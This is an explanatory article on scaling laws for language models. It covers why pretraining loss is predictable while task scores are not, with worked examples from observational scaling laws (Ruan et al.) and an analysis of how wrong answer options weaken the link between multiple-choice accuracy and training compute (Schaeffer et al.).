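# Observational scaling laws and the difficulty of predicting what language models can do

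## Why loss is predictable and task scores are disputed

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, until it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. For years they have built larger models and trained them on more text, and researchers have tried to predict how much this will improve the models. Their main tool is the scaling law, a curve they fit to results from existing models and extend to models nobody has trained yet.

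Scaling curves work well for a model's average error at predicting the next token. They are much less reliable for the tasks people care about, such as arithmetic, exam questions and programming, and researchers disagree about how much less and why. Two papers joined this existing debate. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 public models to predict scores on complex tasks from scores on simpler ones, and called the resulting curves observational scaling laws. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) looked for the point at which scores on multiple-choice tests stop following the size of the training run.

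### Loss and the compute scaling law

A model's pretraining loss is its average penalty for predicting each next token in a large body of text. The penalty for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss is named after pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text.

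Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured this loss on models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. It fell along a smooth curve as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of text or the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. They estimated training compute as 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which is still the usual estimate. The 6 comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter when the model reads a token, plus about twice as many operations to work out the corrections afterwards. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss, which differed by a few percent between deep, narrow models and shallow, wide ones of the same size.

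A compute scaling law puts this regularity into a formula. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic version:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, L is loss, and A and α are positive constants. L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, since text is never perfectly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent α at about 0.05, using a version of the formula without the floor. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

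To fit the law, a developer trains a series of small models with the same recipe, records each model's compute and final loss, and finds the constants that best fit the data. On log-log axes, the loss above the floor forms a nearly straight line, which the developer extends to predict the loss at higher compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, follows the same procedure but uses separate terms for parameters and tokens.

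Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI fitted a curve of this form to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using no partial results from the run itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code kept out of the training set with high accuracy.

That success depended on OpenAI designing its training methods to behave alike at every scale. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a less accurate forecast. The Chinchilla formula matched a set of training runs well when the researchers fitted it to all of them. When they fitted it only to the runs that used less compute and forecast the rest, it was less accurate, and increasingly so as the gap in compute grew. Even loss is therefore predictable only for a particular training recipe and over a range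 of compute that someone has tested.

### Why a loss forecast is not enough

A developer who knows that the next model's loss will be 5% lower still doesn't know whether the model will pass a bar exam or help someone write malware. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues point out that this is a problem for everyone with a stake in the forecast. Engineers want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay for an expensive training run. Economists and governments want to anticipate effects on jobs and possible harms, which are hard to predict from loss.

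Regulators have begun to ask for forecasts of this kind. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI that would require developers to estimate when a future system may exceed the highest tier of systemic risk that any of their existing models has reached. It is hard to see how anyone could do that from loss alone. Other methods may also fall short, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how models acquire new capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

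OpenAI did try to forecast GPT-4's performance on one downstream task, a set of Python programming problems called HumanEval. A downstream task is any task on which developers score a trained model, other than next-token prediction itself. OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

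OpenAI could only fit a curve to problems that every model in the series solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because the pass rates on other problems were too low to measure. The method therefore applies to tasks that small models can already do occasionally. It is harder to forecast performance on tasks that small models never seem to do at all.

### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Researchers use this definition most, according to a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Wei, Tay and colleagues added that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted such an ability.

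One example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then the score jumped at the 13-billion-parameter model, which used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, but their score jumped at about 10^23 FLOP, roughly five times as much compute.

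The definition makes two claims, which *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) calls sharpness and unpredictability. The first is that the score jumps suddenly, and the second is that nobody could have foreseen the jump from the smaller models. Either can be true without the other. A score may rise sharply exactly where forecasters expected, or rise slowly when they expected it to stay flat. Wei and colleagues inferred the second claim from the first with a "thus", which is justified only if the forecaster has nothing to go on except the flat part of the same curve.

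One failed forecast concerned Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given a single worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google's PaLM later beat chance without such a change, using about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, so more scale had been enough.

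Wei and colleagues also anticipated much of the criticism of their work. They noted that a test which gives no credit for partly correct answers can hide steady progress. On six of their tasks they also measured the loss on the correct answer, and found that it improved among small models whose scores were still flat. They did not consider this a full explanation, because they could not use it to predict the scale at which the score would jump, and because sharp jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

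### The metric argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned that caveat into a theory. If loss falls smoothly as models grow, the probability p that a model gets any single token right rises smoothly too. But researchers may count an answer as correct only when every token matches. For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, the chance of a fully correct answer is then p to the fifth power, assuming errors on the digits are independent.

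| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The left column rises and the right column falls in even steps. The middle column gains 5 percentage points at the first step and 26 at the last, and its curve bends more sharply when answers are longer.

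Small test sets make the flat part of the curve look flatter. At p = 0.3, a model gets about 0.24% of five-digit answers completely right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a more than 75% chance of scoring zero, in which case a chart will make it look as if it cannot add at all.

To check the theory, the three researchers collected answers from four models in the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact matching, the jump appeared on the longer answers. Rescoring the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the correct answer, made the curve smooth. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact matching. They also went through the emergent abilities that Wei had catalogued on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, and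 found that over 92% appeared under one of two metrics, exact matching or a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" gives strong evidence about why scores seem to jump sharply, but weaker evidence about whether they can be predicted. Computing the next model's exact-match score from its per-digit accuracy, p, requires first forecasting p on that particular task, and a smooth fall in average loss over general text does not guarantee a smooth rise in p on four-digit addition. The calculation also treats digits as independent, which the paper acknowledges they are not. The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, and its limitations section leaves open whether others are real.

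### Measuring the flat part

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, rejected the change of metric. They argued that people who want working code or correct sums care about exact success, and that a smooth curve for another quantity doesn't explain a jump in the one that matters. They agreed that small test sets were a problem, however, and addressed it directly.

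Hu and colleagues' method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem until it succeeds once or twice, with a cap of around 100,000 attempts. The score is successes divided by attempts. A model that would score zero on an ordinary test may succeed once in 100,000 attempts, and a somewhat larger model may succeed more often. Hu and colleagues derived a curve for these success rates from the scaling law for loss. The curve has much the same form as the one in the mirage paper, so the two groups use mostly the same mathematics but disagree about which quantity to plot.

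One study trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the smaller ones to forecast how well the 2.4-billion-parameter model would write code. The forecast was off by 0.05%. That is impressive, but it did not require extrapolating far, since the target was the next size up in a series with a fixed design. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends the approach by modeling the chance of at least one success in k attempts as a function of training compute, where the forecaster can choose k.

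Hu and colleagues found two limits to this approach. First, PassUntil requires tasks that models cannot get right by guessing. On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right, which hides the small improvements the method is meant to detect. Second, on some tasks the success rate rose smoothly but at an increasing rate that their formula could not fit, a pattern they called accelerated emergence. Better measurement removed the jump on these tasks, but the standard forecast was still wrong.

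### From compute to scores

A more direct approach is to plot benchmark scores against training compute and extend the curve, as David Owen did in 2024 with publicly available models. Ruan and colleagues explain that this kind of work uses an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, instead of a power law because scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Owen found averages over many tasks considerably easier to predict from compute than scores on single tasks. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues cite a similar result from Gadre and colleagues, also from 2024. Averages are probably easier to predict because tasks improve at different points, so early and late jumps partly cancel, but this is little help in predicting one particular ability.

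Owen's data also combined several model families, which is a weakness because some developers get far more ability out of the same compute than others. LaMDA's late start at arithmetic is an example. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trains with a similar recipe, such as Meta's Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Combining families is hard to avoid because open families usually have only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable curve.

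Later work has not ended the dispute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) concludes that benchmark accuracy scales predictably with training compute and offers a simple formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse, and that no simple family of curves fits them all. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also describes scaling laws for task scores as much noisier than those for loss.

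Some of this disagreement is about what "predictable" means. OpenAI and Hu and colleagues forecast a larger model's success rate from the measured success rates of smaller models with the same recipe. Owen predicted scores from compute, pooling models that had little in common. Success at one kind of forecast is weak evidence of success at the other, so a claim about predictability needs to specify what the forecast is based on and which model it is for. Ruan and colleagues replaced compute with a capability space, a few numbers that summarise a model's scores on standard benchmarks. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues kept compute and followed individual test questions from the likelihood of the correct answer to the final accuracy score to find where the connection to compute weakens.

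## How observational scaling laws predict one score from others

BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train and scores 31% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question. Qwen1.5-14B took slightly less compute and scores 69%. Ruan and colleagues, who collected these figures, treat this gap as a difference in efficiency between the two model families, though it looks like noise on a plot of score against compute. They hypothesize that measured ability relates to performance on harder tasks in the same way in every family.

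### The three equations

Each model m has a capability vector S_m, its position in the capability space. Three equations connect it to things a researcher can observe:

Benchmark scores: B_i,m ≈ γ_i · S_m

Compute: S_m ≈ θ_f × log(C_m) + ν_f

Target task: log(Y_m / (1 − Y_m)) ≈ β · S_m + α

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results, so a model's score on standard benchmark i is a weighted sum of its capabilities. Within a family f, capabilities rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, C. The slope θ_f and starting level ν_f differ between families, such as BLOOM and Qwen.

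Y is the accuracy to be predicted, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The left side of the last equation is its log-odds, which is 0 at 50% accuracy, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. A straight line in log-odds is a sigmoid in accuracy. (Ruan and colleagues' equations are for error rates, but they fit accuracy, which only flips signs.)

Only the compute equation differs between model families. Substituting it into the target equation gives a straight line in log compute for each family, which is the sigmoid compute law that Owen fitted. A forecaster can also skip compute, using benchmark scores to estimate capabilities and those capabilities to predict the target score. This method can include models such as GPT-4, whose training compute is not public, but it only works for models that someone has already trained and run on the standard benchmarks.

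### From eight benchmarks to three numbers

Ruan and colleagues gathered scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families. Base models are those without later training to follow instructions. Some were general models such as Llama, others specialised in code, and the Phi models were trained partly on synthetic text. The benchmarks were MMLU for general knowledge; ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande for common sense; GSM8K for school mathematics; HumanEval for programming; TruthfulQA for truthfulness; and XWinograd, a multilingual test of which noun a pronoun refers to.

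They used principal component analysis to reduce each model's eight scores to three numbers, which form its capability vector. This method subtracts each benchmark's average, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component, or PC-1. PC-2 is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation while being uncorrelated with PC-1, and PC-3 is found the same way. PC-1 alone accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the top three components together accounted for about 97%.

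PC-1 is roughly an overall average. PC-2 leans towards mathematics and code, and PC-3 mainly towards programming. Within each model family, PC-1 followed log compute closely, with an R² above 0.9 (where 1 means a perfect straight-line fit). The fit was looser for PC-2 and PC-3.

Combining benchmarks helps because each one is informative over only part of the range of model ability. Meta's OPT models score 26% on MMLU at 125 million parameters and 27% at 66 billion, about what guessing would give, while their HellaSwag score rises from 31% to 76%. Between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, HellaSwag has less room left and rises from 78% to 87%, while MMLU rises from 44% to 70%. PC-1, which combines the benchmarks, keeps rising across at least five orders of magnitude of compute.

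Finally, Ruan and colleagues use regression to fit β and α to the weaker models' scores on the target task, then apply the same curve to the stronger models. They also allow for an accuracy floor of up to 20%, though the fitted floor was zero in most experiments.

The paper converts the result into Llama-2-equivalent compute, which is the compute a Llama-2 model would need to do equally well on the task. This makes the result easier to read and puts every model on one horizontal axis.

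### Two-digit multiplication, worked through

Each principal component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so the procedure reduces to a formula with one weight per benchmark and a constant. Ruan and colleagues published these formulas in advance as predictions for future models. The table applies the formula for two-digit multiplication to three models. Each entry is the benchmark's weight times the model's score expressed as a fraction. The table omits GSM8K because Ruan and colleagues excluded it from the arithmetic forecasts, where it would have made prediction too easy.

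| | Weight | OPT-6.7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XWinograd | 6.80 | 4.04 | 5.13 | 5.61 |
| HumanEval | 6.52 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 1.95 |
| ARC-C | 1.95 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| MMLU | 1.62 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| HellaSwag | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Winogrande | −0.63 | −0.42 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| Constant | | −8.00 | −8.00 | −8.00 |
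| **Predicted log-odds** | | −2.75 | −0.27 | 2.01 |
| **Predicted accuracy** | | 6% | 43% | 88% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | | 7.2 × 10^21 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 8.4 × 10^23 |

The log-odds come from unrounded entries, and the accuracies are predictions, not measurements. OPT-6.7B was weak enough to be included in the fitting, but both Llama-2 models were held out.

Compute rises about twelvefold at the first step and tenfold at the second. The log-odds rise by 2.5 and 2.3, which is nearly even, yet predicted accuracy goes from almost nothing to almost everything. The Llama-2 version of the formula makes the same point within one family:

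log-odds = 2.22 × log10(C) − 4.45, with C in units of 10^21 FLOP

Starting at 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP and multiplying by ten each time, it gives accuracies of about 1%, 8%, 46% and 89%.

Inverting the formula gives a model's Llama-2-equivalent compute. For OPT-6.7B, this is about 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP, slightly below what it actually used. For Phi-1.5, it is about 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 46 times its actual training compute. Phi-1.5 appears this efficient partly because the training total excludes the compute used to generate its synthetic training text.

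The largest weight falls on XWinograd, which is odd because resolving pronouns in several languages does not help anyone multiply. Winogrande, another pronoun test, has a negative weight. The contrast is much starker in the formula for three-digit subtraction, where the weights are 34.27 for XWinograd and −7.96 for Winogrande. Benchmark scores rise and fall together, so a regression can give one benchmark a higher weight and another a lower one and still predict well. The weights are therefore useful for computing a forecast, but they are poor evidence about which skills a task requires. Ruan and colleagues' own readings of the weights, such as their conclusion that programming ability drives performance on agent tasks, also call for some caution.

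### How the forecasts did

For most tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and used it to predict the scores of the other 30. They compared these predictions with forecasts from training compute or parameter count alone.

Their main targets were four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With the usual cutoff, many models in the fitting set were already close to perfect on the arithmetic tasks, so they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value for those tasks. On all four tasks, the capability measures predicted the held-out models' scores much more accurately than compute did, and parameter count was even less accurate than compute.

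The Persian forecast is the hardest. Its formula puts Llama-2-7B at about 2% and Llama-2-70B at about 16%, so there was very little signal for locating the start of the rise, and the uncertainty range was wide as a result.

Results like these depend on the choice of cutoff and the number of components. Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because three gave the best predictions in most experiments, so the held-out models had some influence on that choice. But they also varied the cutoff, holding out between 5% and 60% of the models, and three components gave much lower overall error than compute or model size in seven of eight comparisons on the emergent tasks.

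A better safeguard was to publish the formulas in May 2024 and check them that September on 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama-3.1-405B. The forecasts for the emergent tasks remained accurate. For multiplication, this accuracy is only mild evidence, because the curve is already close to 100% for strong models and the forecast would be hard to get wrong. The forecasts for Persian questions and word unscrambling could much more easily have been wrong.

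Ruan and colleagues separately tested predictions on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. They used instruction-tuned models and held out the top 10% on each of two collections of tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. The held-out models included GPT-4 on both and Claude 2 on AgentBench. The predictions were close, but a tenth of a few dozen models is a very small test set. When they held out the top 20% on AgentBench instead, the curve underestimated the stronger models, though its general direction was still right.

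The method can also predict how much a prompting technique will help. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with plain prompting and another to scores with chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples show the model how to reason step by step. The distance between the curves is the predicted gain. Their formulas imply a gain of about 10 percentage points at Llama-2-7B's level of compute (from 6% to 17%) and about 44 points at Llama-2-70B's (from 17% to 61%), so a developer who tried chain-of-thought only on small models would greatly underestimate how much it helps large ones. Self-consistency, which samples five chains of reasoning and combines their final answers, adds about one point at the 7B model's compute and five at the 70B model's.

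The forecast curve for transliterating text into the International Phonetic Alphabet did not match the stronger models' trend, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks covers the skill. The preregistered forecast for GSM8K with plain prompting was somewhat off for the newer models, though still better than a forecast from compute. Compute alone predicted scores on BIG-Bench Hard, an average over many difficult tasks, reasonably well, which left less room for the capability measures to improve the forecast. This fits Owen's finding that averages are easier to forecast than single tasks.

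Fitting a curve to a single model family is much less reliable. Ruan and colleagues tried compute curves on the Qwen1.5 family for the two language tasks and on OPT for the two arithmetic tasks, and each family gave an accurate extrapolation on one task and failed on the other. Their observational method needs several families but not all 77 models. Twelve models were enough to reproduce the chain-of-thought curves if they came from families that cover the capability space well. Random selections did much worse, even with 16 models.

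Ruan and colleagues list several limits of their method. It is meant for studying models after pretraining and does not show how to design a training run. They tested it mostly with simple prompting, without fine-tuning or heavy compute use during inference. The equations also do not account for benchmark questions that leak into training data, and they assume that all models in a family turn compute into capability at the same rate.

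### Later tests of the capability space

The finding that a few numbers summarise many benchmarks has held up on much newer models. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks, including agent and long-context tests that did not exist when Ruan and colleagues began. Only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had scores. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation wherever a group of models had a complete set of scores, and using two factors also gave the best predictions of scores that the researchers had hidden.

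The meaning of the factors is less stable. The larger one is again general capability. The smaller one separates coding and long-context tests from competition mathematics and web search, whereas Ruan and colleagues' PC-2 grouped mathematics with code. Components after the first seem to depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks and models, so labels such as "reasoning capability" should be treated with caution.

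Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that PC-1 is mostly a proxy for model size. Kearns also objects that principal component analysis does not account for measurement error, so quirks of a benchmark's wording or format are counted as capability. The thesis proposes a different statistical model, in which a language model's size influences several capabilities and each benchmark has its own error term.

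Kearns tested both on 4,395 language models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. To predict scores on each subtask, Kearns measured capabilities from the other 18, fitted on the lowest 80% of the target subtask's scores, and tested on the top 20%. The new model had lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' approach. The difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask about the order of events.

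The more useful comparison is with model size alone, which gave an error of 3.56. If PC-1 and the other principal components were only a proxy for size, they should not have predicted so much better than size does. Kearns's criticism is a better reason to avoid calling PC-1 "intelligence" or "general ability" than to distrust the forecasts.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, give some support to both sides. They analysed individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the same public leaderboard and found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark described the data well. The relationship between model size and raw scores varied a lot with the benchmark and with who had submitted the model. Its reliability was 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfectly stable, compared with 0.97 for the relationship between model size and the general factor. This supports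 the idea that an underlying capability scales more regularly than any one score. But the analysis also found benchmark-specific factors, which can't be estimated from scores on other benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues also note that many leaderboard entries are variants of a few base models, which makes samples like Kearns's less informative than their size suggests.

Another difficulty is that the compute equation uses total compute, so it treats a large model trained on little text the same as a small model trained on a lot, if the product of parameters and training tokens is equal. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, separated the two in an analysis of 285 models and 12 benchmarks. They found four correlated skills that scale differently. Mathematical skill depended more on the amount of text (a coefficient of 0.77,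 against 0.43 for parameters), and common-sense reasoning more on parameters (0.84 against 0.38). Two models of one family with equal compute could therefore have different positions in the capability space. This matters when predicting capabilities from compute, but much less for forecasts that start from benchmark scores.

Cai and colleagues also write that Ruan and colleagues' approach leads to "poor fit and weak prediction performance" because it gives each pairing of model family and benchmark its own coefficient. Their main text has no direct comparison to support this, and the description does not match the forecasts above, which use no family coefficients. Their more useful contribution is a range around each prediction. For large models withheld from the fit, nearly all the 95% intervals contained the actual score, although the fit did include smaller models from the same families.

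Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared their method directly with the older one from Ruan and colleagues. They hid a random half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. Their own method, which can use any scores available for a model, had a median error of 4.6 percentage points. The older method had a median error of 5.9 points when it used the eight most widely reported benchmarks, and 12.2 when the researchers first estimated every missing score in the table. The older method is therefore worse at filling gaps in a patchy record, but it was not built for that task. Zeng and Papailiopoulos themselves consider it the better choice for predicting a stronger model's scores from those of weaker models alone.

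Their data also suggest where any such method will struggle. For the typical benchmark, they found another whose scores correlated with it at 0.97, although some of those pairs had as few as five models in common. The lowest figure, 0.62, was for a suite of safety tests.

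## Why multiple-choice accuracy loses its link to compute

Ruan and colleagues avoided relying on the weak link between compute and task scores by predicting scores from other scores. Schaeffer and colleagues investigated why the link is weak, using multiple-choice tests. Evaluation software looks up the probability the model gives to each listed option and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, so the model never writes an answer. Every step from probability to grade is simple arithmetic, so they could check how well the result still followed compute after each step.

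### From likelihood to accuracy

The calculation starts with the log likelihood of the correct answer, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model would continue the question with exactly that text. It covers one answer to one question, whereas pretraining loss is an average over a large body of text.

Undoing the logarithm gives the answer's vocabulary probability, which is its probability among everything the model could have produced from its vocabulary. Because the probability is spread over so many possible outputs, this number is often small even when the model can answer correctly.

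The software then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

share of correct answer = p(correct) / (sum of p over all listed options)

Two common scores come from these shares. Accuracy on a single question is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise. The Brier score adds up squared errors:

Brier score = (1 − share of correct answer)² + sum of (share of each wrong option)²

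It is 0 when the correct option has the whole share and 2 when a single wrong option has the whole share, so lower is better.

The wrong options first matter when the software computes the shares. Suppose a larger model gives the correct answer twice the probability that a smaller model did, but gives one of the three wrong options five times as much:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
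| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Log likelihood of the correct answer | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| Probability of the strongest rival | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability of each other wrong option | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Share of the correct answer | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The log likelihood improves, but every score below it in the table gets worse if it compares the options. This case is realistic because test writers pick wrong options that sound plausible, and a model that has learned more about a subject may assign higher probability to several plausible answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rose together as compute increased. But for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude.

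The vocabulary probability of the correct answer therefore helps little in predicting its share, and the share only partly predicts accuracy. With four options, the model is always right if the share is above one half and always wrong if it is below one quarter. In between, the result depends on how the rest is divided among the other options. At a share of 0.4, the model is right if the other three have 0.2 each and wrong if one of them has the whole 0.6.

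### Question-by-question results

To see how much this matters in practice, Schaeffer and colleagues scored models from five open families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve benchmarks. Several series were made up of training checkpoints from a single model, such as 13 from LLM360's 7-billion-parameter Amber. For every test question, they calculated the score-compute correlation, which measures how closely a family's scores on that question follow training compute.

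On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log likelihood of the correct answer. Converting the log likelihood to a probability over the vocabulary did not change rank correlations, because it kept the values in the same order. When the score became the correct answer's share of the total probability assigned to the answer options, only about 40% of questions were still above 0.75. Switching to the Brier score changed little, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again.

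Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted that log likelihood and vocabulary probability would correlate best with compute, the share and the Brier score less well, and accuracy worst. Across combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, this ordering held at least 82.4% of the time using Pearson correlation, which measures closeness to a straight line. It held at least 85.6% of the time using Spearman rank correlation and 90.4% using Kendall rank correlation.

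The Brier score result qualifies the 2023 "mirage" paper's recommendation to use smoother metrics. Although the Brier score is smooth, it is calculated from shares, and the wrong options have already weakened the link between those shares and compute.

Part of the final drop, from Brier score to accuracy, probably occurs because accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1, which limits how strongly it can correlate with compute. If only the largest of seven models answers a question correctly, the rank correlation with compute is 0.61, even though no model did worse than a smaller one. This does not explain the fall from 90% to 40%, because shares can take any value between 0 and 1.

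Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge two larger limits of their study. It covers only multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood, so it does not show what happens when a model writes out a solution. They also did not backtest by fitting a forecast on weaker models and checking it on stronger ones. Instead, they measured how well scores correlated with compute over whole model families. They suggest that a forecaster could fit a separate trend for each wrong option on each question, but they leave open whether such trends would extrapolate.

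### Whether the errors average out

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that ups and downs on individual questions do not cancel over a whole benchmark, because accuracy depends on whether any single wrong answer is more probable than the correct one. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.04 on each of two questions. If the most probable wrong answer has 0.03 on both, the model gets both right. If the most probable wrong answers have 0.01 and 0.05, their average is still 0.03, but the model gets one question wrong. Average accuracy therefore cannot be worked out from average probabilities alone.

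That is correct, and it is compatible with Owen's and Gadre and colleagues' finding that averages over many tasks are easier to predict than single tasks. The two seem to conflict only if random noise is confused with the overall effect of the wrong options. On a test of 1,000 questions, independent random flips would give the total a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points, so most of the noise cancels. Wrong options that the model rates as likely still lower accuracy, but the size of this effect may change smoothly with compute. A forecaster could then fit a curve to benchmark accuracy without modelling any wrong option.

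*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by researchers at Apple, supports this reading. Across models trained with one recipe, benchmark accuracy followed S-shaped curves when plotted against log probability, evaluation loss and the Brier score, mostly with an R² above 0.95. The wrong-option mechanism therefore explains erratic scores on single questions convincingly, but it is a weaker explanation for why whole benchmarks are hard to forecast.

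### How often loss predicts a benchmark score

The usual way to forecast a benchmark takes two steps, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) sets out: fit a curve from training compute to loss, then a second curve from loss to the benchmark score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tested how often the second works by re-examining Gadre and colleagues' results on 46 tasks. In the best case, the score follows a simple formula,

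y = a × exp(c × x) + b

where x is the loss on held-out text, y is the task score, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit a law of this kind. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were very noisy, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

The 39% is only the share of tasks that suited one kind of formula in one set of experiments, and a different method could do better on the rest. Lourie and colleagues counted sharp S-shaped rises as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate from the flat part of the curve before the rise, but Ruan and colleagues predicted several such rises from benchmark scores.

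Their other finding, that seemingly harmless changes to the setup could change the trend, is harder to work around. Models trained on two web-text collections, C4 and RedPajama, showed the same relation between loss and HellaSwag scores when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code instead, C4 looked much better. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training collection seemed to give better results.

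Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, and three of them showed different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down as loss changed in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean curve in the other study. Gadre and colleagues had used fewer answer choices, which would matter if rival options drive accuracy, but the two studies also differed in model architecture and question format. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the other study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

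Results look much more regular when the training data stay the same. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models from 14 million to 600 million parameters fell on a single steadily rising or falling curve for every task when plotted against validation loss, whether the developers had repeated the training text or paraphrased it. These models are small, and fitting a curve to finished runs doesn't show that it can predict new ones. But the contrast suggests that a good part of the difficulty comes from comparing models trained on different data, which can have the same loss but different abilities.

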